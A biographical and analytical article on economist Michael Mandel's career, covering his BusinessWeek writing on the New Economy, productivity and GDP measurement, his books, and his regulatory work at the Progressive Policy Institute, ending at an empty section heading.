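# Michael Mandel's career: from BusinessWeek chief economist to the Progressive Policy Institute

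## Harvard, New York University and the New Economy at BusinessWeek, 1978–1999

Michael Mandel is an American economist and journalist who has spent most of his working life on one subject, the effect of new technology on economic growth. He wrote for the magazine BusinessWeek from 1989 to 2009. Since 2010 he has been chief economist of the Progressive Policy Institute (PPI), a centrist Democratic think tank in Washington. He came to journalism from university teaching, and to economics from mathematics. In his CV, Mandel gives these dates:

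| Years | Degree or post |
|---|---|
| 1978 | A.B. in applied mathematics, summa cum laude, Harvard |
| 1981, 1985 | A.M. and PhD in economics, Harvard |
| 1985–89 | Assistant professor of economics, Stern School of Business, New York University |
| 1989–92 | Associate economics editor, BusinessWeek |
| 1992–2001 | Economics editor, BusinessWeek |
| 2001–09 | Chief economist, BusinessWeek |
| 2010 onward | Chief economist, PPI; president of his consulting firm, South Mountain Economics |

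Mandel spent twenty years at the magazine, according to his CV. Some online biographies say twelve, but that is too low, because the cover stories listed in his CV run from July 1992 to November 2009.

He wrote more than fifty of those cover stories, including early ones on immigration in 1992 and the economics of crime in 1993. The crime story was part of the entry that won BusinessWeek a National Magazine Award. By the mid-1990s he had turned to the question he became known for, whether computers had changed how the American economy grows.

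### Labor productivity and the New Economy

Labor productivity is output per hour of work, and over the long run it determines how fast living standards can rise. In *The New Economy*, Dean Baker (2000) preferred it to total output because gross domestic product (GDP) would rise if everyone switched to a sixty-hour week, yet most people would not think themselves better off.

American labor productivity grew by nearly 3% a year between 1948 and 1973 and by only about 1% a year afterwards, as the journalist Jeff Madrick recounted in The New York Review of Books in March 1998. Output per hour doubles in a little over 23 years at the faster rate but takes about 70 years at the slower one. Economists did not agree on what caused the slowdown. It was more puzzling because businesses had increased their spending on computers by more than 30% a year since the early 1970s, yet the national figures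 had not improved.

The slowdown also set what economists called the economy's speed limit. Output can grow only as fast as the sum of growth in the amount of work people do and growth in productivity, the amount they produce per unit of work. In the 1990s the labor force and productivity were each growing at about 1% a year, so the limit was roughly 2%, or 2.5% on more optimistic estimates. On the standard view, once unemployment was low, faster growth would push up wages and then prices.

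The New Economy was the claim that information technology and globalization had raised this limit, so that the country could grow faster without inflation. BusinessWeek was among its most persistent advocates. In November 1997 its editor-in-chief, Stephen Shepard, told readers to forget 2% growth and think of 3% or even 4%, though further on he put the limit at 3% to 3.5%. The Economist's article *Assembling the new economy*, from September 1997, divided supporters of the idea into moderates, who thought the sustainable growth rate was rising, and enthusiasts, who believed that inflation and the business cycle, the alternation of expansions and recessions, had ended. Mandel was never one of the enthusiasts, for reasons that are clear from his first book.

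### *The High-Risk Society*

In *The High-Risk Society: Peril and Promise in the New Economy*, published in November 1996, Mandel tried to explain why Americans felt so anxious in a growing economy. He argued that the growth and the anxiety had the same source. His publisher, Times Business, presented the book as an account of the security Americans were losing, which it called the "high price for prosperity."

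Kirkus Reviews (1996) described the history behind Mandel's argument. Corporate life offered low risks and high rewards in the 1950s and 1960s, then high risks and low rewards in the 1970s and 1980s. In the 1990s the risks remained, but large rewards were possible again for those who took them. Fast technical change, deregulation and corporate downsizing had spread turbulence once found only in financial markets through the whole economy, and loyalty and seniority no longer protected anyone. Mandel advised both companies and workers to embrace risk. Companies should put money into new products and untested forms of organization, and workers should invest in education and accept that they would change jobs or work for themselves.

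He also proposed ways to soften the losses. One was income averaging, which taxes people on their income over several years so that a bad year offsets a good one. Another was to link pay to futures markets, presumably so that workers could insure against a fall in the going wage, as farmers do with the price of wheat. Publishers Weekly, in a short and mostly warm review of *The High-Risk Society*, called these "wages-and-income financial markets" far-out and found their function less than clear.

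Kirkus made the more serious complaint, that Mandel conceded people with savings and education can bear more risk than others but said little about the inequality that would follow if everyone took his advice. The criticism is fair, because insurance against falling wages helps people who already have a wage worth insuring, and the book's case rested on aggregate growth.

John Rothchild (1996), in *Just Speculating*, attacked the history instead. He compared Mandel's book with James Grant's *The Trouble With Prosperity*, released by the same publisher in the same month, and agreed with Grant that there never was an Age of Security. Every cycle makes and destroys fortunes, he argued, and the investment that everyone thinks is safe is usually overpriced. In the 1950s that was bonds. In 1996, Grant feared, it was the stocks that Mandel wanted people to buy. Most of this evidence concerns investors,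 but Mandel was writing largely about jobs, so it only partly answers his claim. His advice on stocks did well for more than three years, until the market turned. Rothchild also found the prose dull and repetitive. His example was a line that nonetheless summarizes Mandel's thinking in the 1990s very well, about an economy in which "the sources of growth are also the sources of uncertainty."

### "The New Business Cycle"

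Four months later he applied the same idea to the whole economy in *The New Business Cycle*, Business Week's cover story of March 31, 1997, which he wrote with help from Andy Reinhardt in San Francisco. Mandel argued that information technology had made the economy dependent on a new and more volatile industry. The expansion was then six years old, and many people thought that computers had tamed the business cycle by helping companies control their inventories. Alan Greenspan, chairman of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), had told Congress in February that information technology had made business operations more stable.

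He began with the size of the high-tech sector. Over the previous three years it had supplied 27% of GDP growth, compared with 14% for housing and 4% for autos, the two industries whose ups and downs had traditionally signaled recessions. Over the latest year its share was 33%. These are accounting shares based on the magazine's own definition of the sector, and more than half of the three years' growth came from the rest of the economy. Still, the figures show that high tech had overtaken housing and autos as a source of growth. Americans were spending $282 billion a year on information technology hardware, 17% more than on new motor vehicles and parts.

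The same fact explained the low inflation. Falling prices for computers and communications equipment offset rising pay for programmers and technicians. Chips and software were also expensive to design but cheap to copy, so higher demand lowered the average cost per unit, whereas costs at a car factory near full capacity would have risen. Outside high tech, the economy was growing at only 1.8% a year, and demand for workers was too weak to push up pay. Real wages for nonsupervisory workers had risen by just 0.3% in a year.

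High tech was also more volatile than the auto industry, because its sales depended on whether a compelling new product had just arrived. Demand had fallen in 1985, shortly before Intel's 80386 chip, and again in early 1990. A similar slump would now do more damage, and its effects would reinforce one another. Technology was the largest single item in many corporate capital budgets, and companies that had already shed workers would find it the easiest expense to postpone. Falling profits would reduce product development and venture capital, and slower innovation would then give customers less reason to replace their machines.

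High-tech workers also supported a good deal of other spending. Mandel cited a study by the Seattle economist Richard Conway in which each Microsoft job created 6.7 others in Washington state, compared with 3.8 for each Boeing job. Part of the difference came from almost $800 million in stock-option income in a single year, so this support would shrink if share prices fell.

Mandel used the railroads as a precedent for a technology that could transform the country over decades and still contribute to severe slumps lasting a few years. Between 1869 and 1893, the mileage of American track quadrupled, railroads received almost 20% of all investment, and the economy grew by about 5% a year. But overbuilding largely caused the panic of 1873, and the depression that began in 1893 grew much worse when the railroads stopped laying track.

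Mandel thought the trouble might already have begun. Technology stocks were down 15% since mid-January, chip sales were 14% lower than a year earlier, and no must-have product was in sight. Because the Fed was watching retail sales and housing starts, it might miss the slowdown and raise interest rates. Mandel concluded that a recession led by high tech was not inevitable, but "for the first time, it's possible, and the odds are rising."

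This was a false alarm in 1997. By September, GDP had grown at an annual rate of 3.6% over eighteen months, and unemployment was below 5%. Investment in information technology rose by 20% a year, after inflation, from 1995 through 2000. The slump came about four years after the article. The technology-heavy Nasdaq stock index fell by half between March and December 2000, and the National Bureau of Economic Research, which dates American recessions, determined that the next one began in March 2001.

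When the downturn came, it followed Mandel's description closely. His colleague Peter Coy (2001) reported in *The New Economy* that technology investment was shrinking at an annual rate of 6% in the first half of 2001, that orders for telecom equipment had dropped by more than a quarter in three months, and that startups could hardly raise money at any price. Mandel had set no date, so strictly speaking he was not early, but a reader of his list of warning signs would have expected trouble within months. He was right about the mechanism but had no way of timing it. He returned to the warning in 2000 with a book, *The Coming Internet Depression*.

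In 1998 Mandel and his BusinessWeek colleague Dean Foust won the Gerald Loeb Award, a leading American prize for business journalism and Mandel's best-known award, for a package of articles on the New Economy. The package included "The New Business Cycle" and "How Long Can It Last?", from May 1997, so the judges rewarded a warning about the boom as well as the case for it. In August 1998 Mandel conceived and edited a special issue, "The 21st Century Economy."

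He also kept some contact with academic economics. In *Going for the Gold*, an article for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Mandel (1999) examined the growing business of economists serving as expert witnesses. He expected this to improve legal and regulatory decisions, but worried that consulting income would draw professors away from research and inhibit debate. He suggested that professors might need a new standard of behavior.

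### The sceptics and the data

Paul Krugman made the best-known attack on BusinessWeek's doctrine in *Speed Trap*, a December 1997 column for the online magazine Slate. He criticized Shepard, who had defended the New Economy partly by saying that official statistics missed much of the productivity growth in a high-tech service economy. Krugman replied that this might be true but would change nothing. Productivity is output divided by the number of workers, so if the statistics understate productivity growth and the count of workers is right, they must understate output growth by the same amount.

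Krugman had worked through an example that summer in Harvard Business Review's *How Fast Can the U.S. Economy Grow?* (1997). Suppose the labor force grows by 1% a year and productivity by 2.5%, but the statistics capture only 1 point of the productivity growth. The economy's true speed limit is then 3.5%, but measured growth at that limit would be 2%, as it was at the time. If the Fed aimed for measured growth of 3.5%, it would really be aiming for 5%. Krugman estimated that such a policy from 1990 to 1996 would have pushed unemployment down to about 2%. On globalization, he argued that foreign competition affected at most a quarter of the economy, and that a country's output can grow only as fast as its own workforce and productivity allow, however large the world market.

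The logic is sound and refutes Shepard's point about hidden productivity. It weakens Mandel's article much less, because the article relied on falling technology prices and weak demand for labor outside high tech. Krugman himself thought the real puzzle was why wages were rising so slowly when unemployment was so low. Mandel had offered an explanation nine months earlier, but it did not hold for long, as wage growth rose from 2.1% in 1995 to above 6% by late 2000.

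Madrick doubted that computers' effect on growth was large. He cited the Fed economist Daniel Sichel, who had estimated how much computers could add to growth, using the amount businesses had invested in them and the return on that investment. With normal returns the contribution was at most 0.31 percentage points a year, and with unusually high returns 0.61, before allowing for how quickly computers wear out. Neither would bring back the growth of the 1960s. Madrick also made a comparison with the railroads, which in their heyday had made up 15% to 18% of the nation's capital stock, compared with 3% or 4% for computers and software.

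Mandel and Madrick were measuring different things, so their claims don't conflict. Computers accounted for nearly 20% of each year's new investment, about the share that railroads once had, but only a small share of the accumulated stock, because companies scrap them so soon. Mandel's comparison holds for a boom and a bust, where annual spending is what matters. The stock is a better guide to the long-run effect on productivity, so Madrick had reason to be doubtful.

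Other critics attributed the good figures to luck. *The New Economy*, an online guide to the debate from NYU's Stern School, where Mandel had taught, listed the temporary factors: a lull in health-care costs, a strong dollar that made imports cheap, lower interest rates, and workers too nervous to ask for raises. Productivity had risen by 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 1997, but two good years were too few to establish a trend. Krugman called the rise "probably just a statistical blip."

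Labor productivity grew by nearly 3% a year from 1996 to 2000, according to Robert Gordon's *Technology and Economic Performance in the American Economy* (2002), while unemployment fell to 3.9%. Gordon, a leading sceptic, admitted that his earlier explanation of low inflation had given too little weight to the productivity revival. Like Mandel, he still counted falling computer prices among the causes, and he also listed cheap imports, cheap energy and the lull in medical costs. Sichel also revised his estimates, and by 2000 he and his Fed colleague Stephen Oliner were attributing half of the acceleration in productivity to better-equipped workers.

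Some of the apparent leap came from a change in measurement, since revisions in 1999 raised the growth rate for 1972–95 from 1.1% to 1.5%. Gordon also thought the revival was fragile, because much of it depended on a doubling in the growth rate of computer investment, which could not continue. Some of the buyers were internet companies that had gone bankrupt by early 2001. In *U.S. Economic Growth in the Information Age*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Dale Jorgenson of Harvard agreed that the investment boom was unsustainable but thought the country's growth prospects had improved considerably.

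Baker, writing in March 2000 as the Nasdaq peaked, wanted to judge productivity growth over whole business cycles. By that measure, it was 1.9% a year in the 1990s, above the 1.4% of the 1980s but far below the 2.9% of the 1960s. Rapid growth since 1995 had coincided with a growing trade deficit and with stock prices that had risen more than twice as much as profits over a decade. Baker wrote that if rapid productivity growth survived the crash he expected, that would be evidence of a New Economy. Rapid growth did survive the crash, continuing for about three years after the 2001 recession before fading in the middle of the decade.

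## Two books and a change of mind about innovation, 2000–2009

In October 2000, seven months after the Nasdaq peaked, Mandel published *The Coming Internet Depression*, which returned to the warning of "The New Business Cycle." It begins with a short history of instability. Farming economies suffered when harvests failed, and trading economies suffered when wars or currency manipulation interrupted trade. Industrial economies had booms and busts in investment and credit, until governments learned to soften them with deposit insurance, unemployment insurance and changes in interest rates. In February 2000 the expansion became the longest in American history, and more and more people thought it could continue indefinitely. Mandel believed policymakers did not yet know how to manage the New Economy's own cycle.

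### *The Coming Internet Depression*

The weak point was how investors paid for innovation. Mandel dated the New Economy from August 9, 1995, when Netscape, the maker of an early web browser, first sold shares to the public. Venture capital, money that investors put into young companies in exchange for a stake, then poured into the industry. Publishers Weekly (2000), reviewing the book, quoted his remark that investors were betting on "innovations that have not yet been conceived of." He later told Wen Stephenson of the PBS program Frontline that during the boom each innovation raised share prices, which paid for the next round of innovation, and that the same loop could run in reverse.

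L. Gordon Crovitz, an executive at Dow Jones, set out Mandel's sequence in his Wall Street Journal review, *How to Think About Dot-Coms Coming Down* (2000). Technology shares fall steeply and large corporations cut their technology budgets. Venture capital disappears, and young companies can no longer sell shares to the public. Established companies then face fewer new rivals, so innovation tapers off. Technology prices level off or rise, and productivity growth slows. The Fed, working from poor measures of the New Economy, misjudges the slump. Kirkus Reviews (2000) noted Mandel's fear that the Fed could also start the trouble by raising interest rates, which would cut off capital for startups.

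Mandel wanted the government to spend more on research. He thought it might even have to "take a hand in the high-tech sector," though he conceded that this was not politically feasible at the time.

Crovitz thought Mandel had mistaken ordinary creative destruction for a depression. Creative destruction is Joseph Schumpeter's term for how markets replace weak businesses with better ones. America once had more than 200 carmakers, and cars kept improving as most of those companies failed. Investors had financed websites that few customers wanted, such as pets.com. Crovitz expected funding to return once investors had learned how to value internet companies, and he expected growth to be slower but sustainable.

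The financial part of Mandel's forecast came true. By October 2002 the Nasdaq had lost 78% of its peak value, and the recession of 2001 began with a slump in business investment. At least 210 internet companies closed in 2000 and 537 in 2001, according to a review by the former IBM executive John Patrick in strategy+business's *Best Business Books 2004*. Venture capital shrank, and Mandel wrote in 2009 that it had more or less stagnated since 2001.

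The later steps did not happen. Consumer prices for computers kept falling, by an average of 22% a year from 1998 to 2007, and labor productivity continued to grow rapidly. The Fed started cutting its main interest rate in January 2001, two months before the recession began, and lowered it from 6.5% to 1.75% during the year. The recession lasted eight months. Dot-com companies announced nearly 100,000 layoffs through the end of 2001, but strategy+business put these at under 10% of the national total that year.

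J. Bradford DeLong and Lawrence Summers (2001), in *The "New Economy"*, gave a reason why productivity might survive the crash. They measured an industry's contribution to productivity growth as its share of spending multiplied by the rate at which its costs fall. For example, if computers are 5% of spending and their costs fall by 20% a year, they contribute one percentage point. If lower prices lead customers to spend 6% on computers, the contribution rises to 1.2 points. Share prices do not enter the calculation, and they thought the crash revealed "next to nothing" about the technology's long-run importance. They also thought dot-com profits had disappointed because computers and networks were increasing competition. Mandel had tied innovation closely to startups, but established chipmakers could pay for research out of their own profits.

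Crovitz was therefore closer to the truth about the economy as a whole, although a recession he had not expected began within three months of his review. The paperback came out in October 2001, a month before the recession ended, with the title shortened from *The Coming Internet Depression* to *The Internet Depression*.

### *Rational Exuberance*

By 2004 the economy was growing quickly again, and Mandel worried less about another bust than about Americans becoming less willing to take risks. *Rational Exuberance*, subtitled *Silencing the Enemies of Growth and Why the Future Is Better Than You Think*, divides growth into two kinds. Exuberant growth comes from large technological breakthroughs and the risky finance behind them, while cautious growth comes from accumulating capital and improving existing products.

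In *America's Real Global Responsibility* (2004), an excerpt published in The Globalist, Mandel argued that the United States could not win through cautious growth, because other countries saved more and had cheaper workers. Its advantage, in his view, was that it could afford to take an expensive risk and lose, as it had just done with telecoms and dot-coms. Inventing new products would keep it a step ahead of China and India in development, and they could move up into the industries it left behind.

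*Rational Exuberance by Michael Mandel* (2008), a reader's notes on the book, records the arithmetic behind this. Mandel expected the population to grow by 27% between 2005 and 2035, but the number of people aged 25 to 64 by only 12%. Each worker would have to produce 13% more to keep income per person level. Cautious growth, at 1.1% a year, would raise productivity by 39% over the thirty years, and exuberant growth, at roughly twice that rate, would raise it by 92%. After allowing for the 13%, income per person would be about 22% higher with cautious growth and 69% higher with exuberant growth. Mandel considered the budget deficit and the loss of a few hundred thousand jobs to other countries minor compared with that gap. The calculation shows how much breakthroughs would be worth, but doesn't estimate how likely they were.

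He named five candidates: wireless and broadband communications, biotechnology, nanotechnology, new energy sources such as solar power and fuel cells, and commercial space travel. His assessments were more guarded than the subtitle. He considered telecoms the best bet because the technology already worked, though a few large companies dominated the market. Solar power and fuel cells were immature. A new biotech drug would help the economy only if it reduced total health spending, since otherwise it would merely take money from an older treatment. Nanotechnology still needed an equivalent of the transistor to begin improving steadily. The advice in the notes is not to invest in space travel, though Patrick understood Mandel to see enormous potential in it.

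Mandel also warned that the 2010s could turn out like the 1970s, when productivity slowed, which he attributed partly to the disappointments of nuclear power and space travel. If innovation slowed, companies would need fewer graduates and graduates' pay would suffer.

Mandel's "enemies of growth" included several of the country's best-known economists. He wrote that their study of capital accumulation was like making the crust of a cherry pie without the filling. *Rational exuberance and the story of the US economy* (Denning, 2004) listed some of the remarks he objected to. Alan Blinder of Princeton had found it implausible that America spent far too little on innovation. Martin Feldstein of Harvard had said that pressure to cut costs would have raised productivity growth even without new information technology. N. Gregory Mankiw, then chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers, had warned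 against overstating the productivity speed-up, and Krugman had called technology "not a magic elixir." In these remarks, the economists doubted how much technology could do but did not ignore it. Blinder appeared with Mandel on WBUR's *Rational Exuberance* (2004), a public radio discussion of the book.

The economics blog Angry Bear pressed this point in *Is R&D Exuberance Rational?*. Economists accept that research benefits society beyond the company that pays for it, and many support public funding for that reason. But they also ask what else the money could buy, and Mandel had said little about that. He had complained that federal nondefense research fell relative to GDP in the Clinton years. The blog pointed out that this category was only about a tenth of American research spending, and that civilian research of all kinds had risen from 63% of the total in 1992 to 75% in 2000.

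Jonathan Hoenig, a free-market hedge fund manager who reviewed *Rational Exuberance* (2004) in Capitalism Magazine, enjoyed the book's optimism. But he thought Mandel's charge that Milton Friedman ignored technology was flimsy, that the book gave too few examples of promising companies, and that its proposals for health insurance for the unemployed and wider unemployment insurance resembled the New Deal. These proposals are consistent with *The High-Risk Society*, where Mandel also wanted people to take more risks with more protection. Hoenig most admired the defense of modern finance, including the idea that markets now spread risk so widely that even a collapse like Enron's could not disrupt them. That part of the book aged worst, because in 2008 losses on securitized mortgages spread through the whole financial system.

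### "Unmasking the Economy"

Mandel saw innovation as America's strength, so he had to explain why official figures in the mid-2000s showed weak investment, almost no saving and a huge trade deficit. In "Unmasking the Economy," BusinessWeek's cover story of February 13, 2006, he argued that the figures left out intangible investment, meaning spending on research, training, design and brands. When a company buys a $1 million machine, statisticians count it as investment, which adds $1 million to GDP. At the time, when a company paid its engineers $1 million to design a product, statisticians counted the spending as a cost, which reduced the company's profits by the same amount and left GDP unchanged.

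Mandel's example was Apple, which spent at least $800 million on research and brand development in 2005. None of it counted as investment, so the statistics treated the company as a reseller of Chinese-made iPods. Carolina Journal's *Some New Economic Yardsticks* gives his main results. With intangibles included, investment was 25.1% of the economy, compared with 18.3% officially, and it had risen since the 1970s. By this measure, saving was positive, the 2001 recession was more severe, and the recovery was stronger, which would make *The Coming Internet Depression* look more accurate.

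Within days, Representative David Dreier used the article's Apple example in a House speech, *Dreier Highlights the Strengths of our Knowledge Economy* (2006), along with the finding that ten large companies had raised research spending by 42% since 2000 but capital spending by only 2%. The World Leadership Forum named Mandel economic journalist of the year, partly for this article.

Mandel's BusinessWeek article implied that GDP was $1 trillion too low. Gal Beckerman wrote a scathing response in the Columbia Journalism Review, *BusinessWeek Has a Big Idea* (2006), arguing that intangibles were too subjective to measure and that counting them would "Enron-ize" the national accounts. Mandel won the argument on research, at least, when the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles GDP, began counting research and development as investment in 2013, though it still leaves out training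 and brands.

His argument about the trade deficit was much weaker. In a reply reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Mandel and Setser on intangible values* (2006), Mandel argued that the country was borrowing abroad "to fund an enormous amount in investment in intangibles," which would earn the money to repay its debts. The article also cited an economist's estimate that counting exports of know-how eliminated the deficit.

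The Economist's answer, which Vistesen quoted at length, follows from an accounting identity. A country's external deficit is the difference between what it invests and what it saves. Suppose it invests $1,600 billion and saves $1,000 billion, so it must borrow $600 billion. If statisticians reclassify $1,000 billion of business costs as investment, profits and therefore saving rise by $1,000 billion too. Investment becomes $2,600 billion and saving becomes $2,000 billion, so the country still borrows $600 billion.

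Reclassification could still show that the borrowed money was being put to good use. Intangible investment had reached about $1 trillion a year by the late 1990s, but the economist Brad Setser reported on the Council on Foreign Relations site that it slowed sharply after 2000, just as the deficit soared. A rise in intangible investment therefore could not explain the increase in borrowing.

In *Mandel v. Setser. Round two* (2006), he also tested whether America's foreign earnings could cover both its interest payments and its trade deficit. At 5% interest, $15 trillion of foreign liabilities would cost $750 billion a year, and the trade deficit was $1 trillion. America's $11 trillion of foreign assets would therefore have to earn almost 16%. This test is demanding, because a country can keep borrowing to pay interest without its debt outgrowing its economy. But covering the trade deficit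 alone would still have required a 9% return. Higgins and Klitgaard of the New York Fed likewise concluded that intangible capital was unlikely to be large enough to change America's position as a net debtor.

### "The Real Cost of Offshoring"

Sixteen months later, in *The Real Cost of Offshoring* (2007), Mandel argued that the statistics also erred in the opposite direction, overstating American output when companies moved production to cheaper countries. Susan Houseman of the W.E. Upjohn Institute for Employment Research had identified the problem in *Outsourcing, Offshoring, and Productivity Measurement in U.S. Manufacturing* (2007).

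A furniture company might sell a table for $500, using parts from an American supplier that cost $200, so that the company adds $300 of value. The next year it buys identical parts from China for $150 and still sells the table for $500. Its workers do exactly what they did before, so their real output is still $300. But the import price index tracks the price of the Chinese parts only from the time they start arriving, so it misses the drop from $200 to $150. Statisticians therefore subtract only $150 of imports and credit the company with $350 of output. Mandel called the extra $50 phantom GDP. It makes the company's productivity seem to have risen by 17%.

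Furniture was his main example. Imports rose from $17.2 billion in 2000 to $30.3 billion in 2006, with almost all of the increase coming from China, and the American industry lost 21% of its jobs. Yet official figures showed its output growing by 3% and its productivity by 23% between 2000 and 2005. The chief executive of Hooker Furniture told the magazine that manufacturing in China saved 20% to 25%, but the import price index for furniture had risen by 6.7% since 2003.

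BusinessWeek estimated phantom GDP at $66 billion since 2003. That was half a percent of GDP, but as much as 40% of the growth in manufacturing output. Removing it would also lower productivity growth over three years from 1.8% a year to about 1.6%. Mandel called the calculation tenuous because he had to assume how much companies saved by moving production. Phantom GDP also helped explain why wages lagged behind productivity, since some of the apparent gains did not come from American workers.

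J. Steven Landefeld, the BEA's director, had told the magazine that there was "something real here." But in its formal reply, the BEA denied any significant bias in GDP. It argued that its price data also missed savings when companies switched between American suppliers, which understated domestic output and should offset the error in imports. Nominal GDP, measured in current prices, was correct in any case. The offset is possible, but the BEA did not show that the two errors were of similar size.

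Later research supported Mandel's view that the problem existed. *Offshoring and the State of American Manufacturing* (2010), by Houseman, Kurz and colleagues, found a significant bias in the official statistics. The version published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* (2011) estimated that the bias had added 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points a year to manufacturing growth between 1997 and 2007. In *Outsourcing and Offshoring* (2008), Houseman had thanked Mandel for their conversations, and the two later edited a book on measuring globalization.

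### "Innovation, Interrupted"

Once Mandel doubted the productivity figures, he had less reason to believe in the innovation they seemed to confirm. By March 2009 he was arguing in a talk, described in the blog post *Innovation – Not?* (2009), that the United States had failed at innovation for a decade. He made the full case in *Innovation, Interrupted* (2009), the June 15 cover story.

In 1998 the news had been full of gene therapy, fuel-cell cars, fast satellite internet and micromachines on chips. Ten years later, few of these had much commercial importance. Mandel wrote that no gene therapy had yet won approval, which was true of the United States, though China had approved one in 2003. No official index of innovation exists, so he collected indirect evidence:

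| Indicator | Change from 1998 to 2007 |
|---|---|
| Pharmaceutical, biotech and life-science shares in the S&P 500, after inflation | Down 32% |
| Information technology shares in the S&P 500, after inflation | Down 29% |
| US trade balance in advanced technology products | From a $30 billion surplus to a $53 billion deficit |
| Real earnings of workers with a bachelor's degree | Up 0.4% |
| Real earnings of young college graduates | Down 2.8% |

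Death rates for most age groups under 65 had also fallen more slowly than in the previous decade. Mandel admitted that each indicator had faults. Obesity could explain the death rates, and the trade figures left out services and products that American companies made abroad. The share prices are the weakest evidence, because at the end of 1998 investors were already paying bubble prices for technology. Graduates' pay is stronger evidence, because *Rational Exuberance* had predicted that it would suffer if innovation slowed.

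Mandel also revised the productivity figures. Emi Nakamura and Jon Steinsson of Columbia University had found further faults in the import price data, and two financial bubbles had inflated the output of banks and real estate. After adjusting for both, he lowered the estimate of productivity growth for 1998–2007 from 1.7% a year to about 1.3%, and the estimate of manufacturing growth from 2.6% to 0.8%. His manufacturing correction was several times larger than the one Houseman and her colleagues later estimated.

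Mandel then used the shortfall to explain the financial crisis. With few new products to export, the country borrowed to pay for imports. Lenders and homebuyers accepted the debt because they expected innovation to make everyone richer, and the crash of 2008 came when they lowered those expectations. Paul Romer, the Stanford economist known for his work on innovation, told him that the direct causes lay in regulation and the mispricing of housing risk. Mandel's account may help explain why so many people were willing to borrow and lend, but Romer's better explains why the losses brought down banks.

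In the article, Mandel reversed his judgment of the facts but kept his theory of growth. In 2004 he had thought several breakthroughs might be close, and in 2006 that hidden investment made the economy stronger than it looked. Now he thought only information technology had met expectations, and that one technology could not sustain an industrial revolution. He still believed the other breakthroughs were late and might still come. His example was Organogenesis, a Massachusetts company that won approval for a living skin substitute in 1998 but went bankrupt in 2002 because the product cost more to make than it sold for. By 2009 its sales were growing by more than 20% a year.

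*Promises Kept* (2009), a post on an innovation blog, objected that Mandel was judging innovation a failure because people had not received the jet backpacks they were promised. That is a fair criticism of his comparison with the hopes of 1998, but it does not address his evidence on pay and trade. He had not yet settled on a cause for the shortfall in innovation. Later, at PPI, he put much of the blame on regulation.

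In his last cover story, "The GDP Mirage" (November 9, 2009), Mandel returned to intangible investment and reached the opposite of his 2006 conclusion. He argued that the economy was weaker than it looked because companies were cutting research, design and training to protect short-term profits, and GDP did not record those cuts.

By then McGraw-Hill had agreed to sell the magazine to Bloomberg. Talking Biz News' *Mandel leaving BusinessWeek* (2009) reported on November 22 that Mandel would leave when the sale went through. In a farewell on his blog, he told his colleagues, "Sometimes we were good, sometimes we were great." He said he had definite plans that he was not ready to announce, and would resume blogging elsewhere after a month or two.

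## The Progressive Policy Institute and consulting since 2010: regulation and job counts

Mandel left BusinessWeek when Bloomberg bought it in December 2009, and within a year he had founded two companies. South Mountain Economics handled his research and consulting on innovation and growth. Visible Economy made economic news stories and videos for classrooms. He was also a senior fellow at PPI and at a center for technological innovation at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, according to Talking Biz News' *BusinessWeek staff, one year later* (2010). Visible Economy was short-lived, and his CV no longer lists it. He has kept the consulting firm and both affiliations.

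The Democratic Leadership Council founded PPI in 1989 as a source of new policy ideas. Mandel was a senior fellow there in December 2010 and chief economic strategist by June 2011, a title he still used in 2015. He is now vice president and chief economist, according to his staff page, the Progressive Policy Institute's *Michael Mandel*. He dates the vice presidency from 2021, and his CV applies the chief economist title to his whole time at PPI since 2010.

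### Regulatory accumulation

His first PPI paper, "The Coming Communications Boom?" (July 2010), argued for countercyclical regulation. Governments already cut taxes or spend more in a recession, and Mandel wanted regulators to also go easier on innovative sectors such as communications. Regulators could postpone new rules in a slump, but they could hardly rewrite old ones before it ended. One law professor estimates that a significant federal rule takes roughly four to eight years to complete, while the recession that began in December 2007 lasted eighteen months.

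In *Reviving Jobs and Innovation*, Mandel (2011) made a broader argument that did not depend on the business cycle. He thought the country had too little regulation of finance and too much elsewhere. He called the drop in the number of financial regulators between 2000 and 2007 "a great mistake." In other areas, rules had piled up after the Enron scandal and the attacks of September 11, 2001. Most of them were probably reasonable when agencies adopted them, but he argued that together they could slow innovation, as enough small stones can dam a stream. He called this regulatory accumulation and suggested it might help explain the innovation shortfall he had described at BusinessWeek.

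The history he gave only partly fits that explanation. Employment at federal regulatory agencies was almost flat under Bill Clinton, at 174,000 in 1993 and 173,000 in 2001, and then grew quickly at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Department of Homeland Security. But environmental and workplace regulators lagged far behind. In medicine, Mandel described a vicious circle in which fewer impressive drugs made regulators more sceptical, which in turn made new drugs costlier to develop. On that account, tighter regulation was partly a result of weak innovation.

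### The MelaFind case

In *How the FDA Impedes Innovation*, Mandel (2011) presented MelaFind as an example of a useful product held back by a regulator. MelaFind was a handheld device that photographed a suspicious patch of skin, compared the image with a database and indicated whether the dermatologist should test the patch for melanoma. The manufacturer, Mela Sciences, had compared the device with a panel of dermatologists and believed it had passed the test the FDA agreed to. FDA staff nevertheless judged it "not approvable." An outside advisory panel voted narrowly in its favor in November 2010, but the agency had still not approved it seven months later.

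The staff had four objections. MelaFind did not do significantly better than the experienced dermatologists in the study. The company had tested it only on lesions those dermatologists had already picked out. It missed some melanomas, so relying on it to do fewer biopsies could harm patients. Nobody had shown that it could make an inexperienced doctor as good as a trained one. Mandel read these as demands that no first-generation device could meet. Rejecting MelaFind, he wrote, would be like rejecting the first cell phone because callers might mishear important messages.

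His larger point was that new technologies often perform poorly at first and improve later. The first cars were less reliable than horses, and the first personal computers could do little compared with the mainframes of the day. A regulator that insists on high performance at the start will block products that would later have become cheap and good. An agency that studies one application at a time will tend to overlook this loss.

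The cell phone comparison is weak, though, because a caller can ask someone to repeat a sentence, while a patient whose doctor skips a biopsy may not learn of the mistake until the cancer has spread. Mandel also treated the staff's doubts as requirements they had not stated. They pointed out that a device that missed some melanomas could do harm if it also led doctors to test less, but they did not ask for one that never missed any. The second objection mattered for his own case too, since he expected the device to be especially useful to overworked or less experienced doctors, and the trial had not tested it on the lesions those doctors would choose.

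Mandel testified on medical devices before a House subcommittee in July 2011. The FDA approved MelaFind that November for use by specially trained dermatologists, so the delay was shorter than he had feared. But the device sold poorly, its maker eventually gave it up, and the steady improvement he had expected after approval did not come. Under the Progressive Policy Institute's proposed remedy, a new product would have to show both that it worked and that it made economic sense, but would need to beat existing products on only one of the two. A treatment as good as the old one but cheaper would then qualify.

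### The Regulatory Improvement Commission

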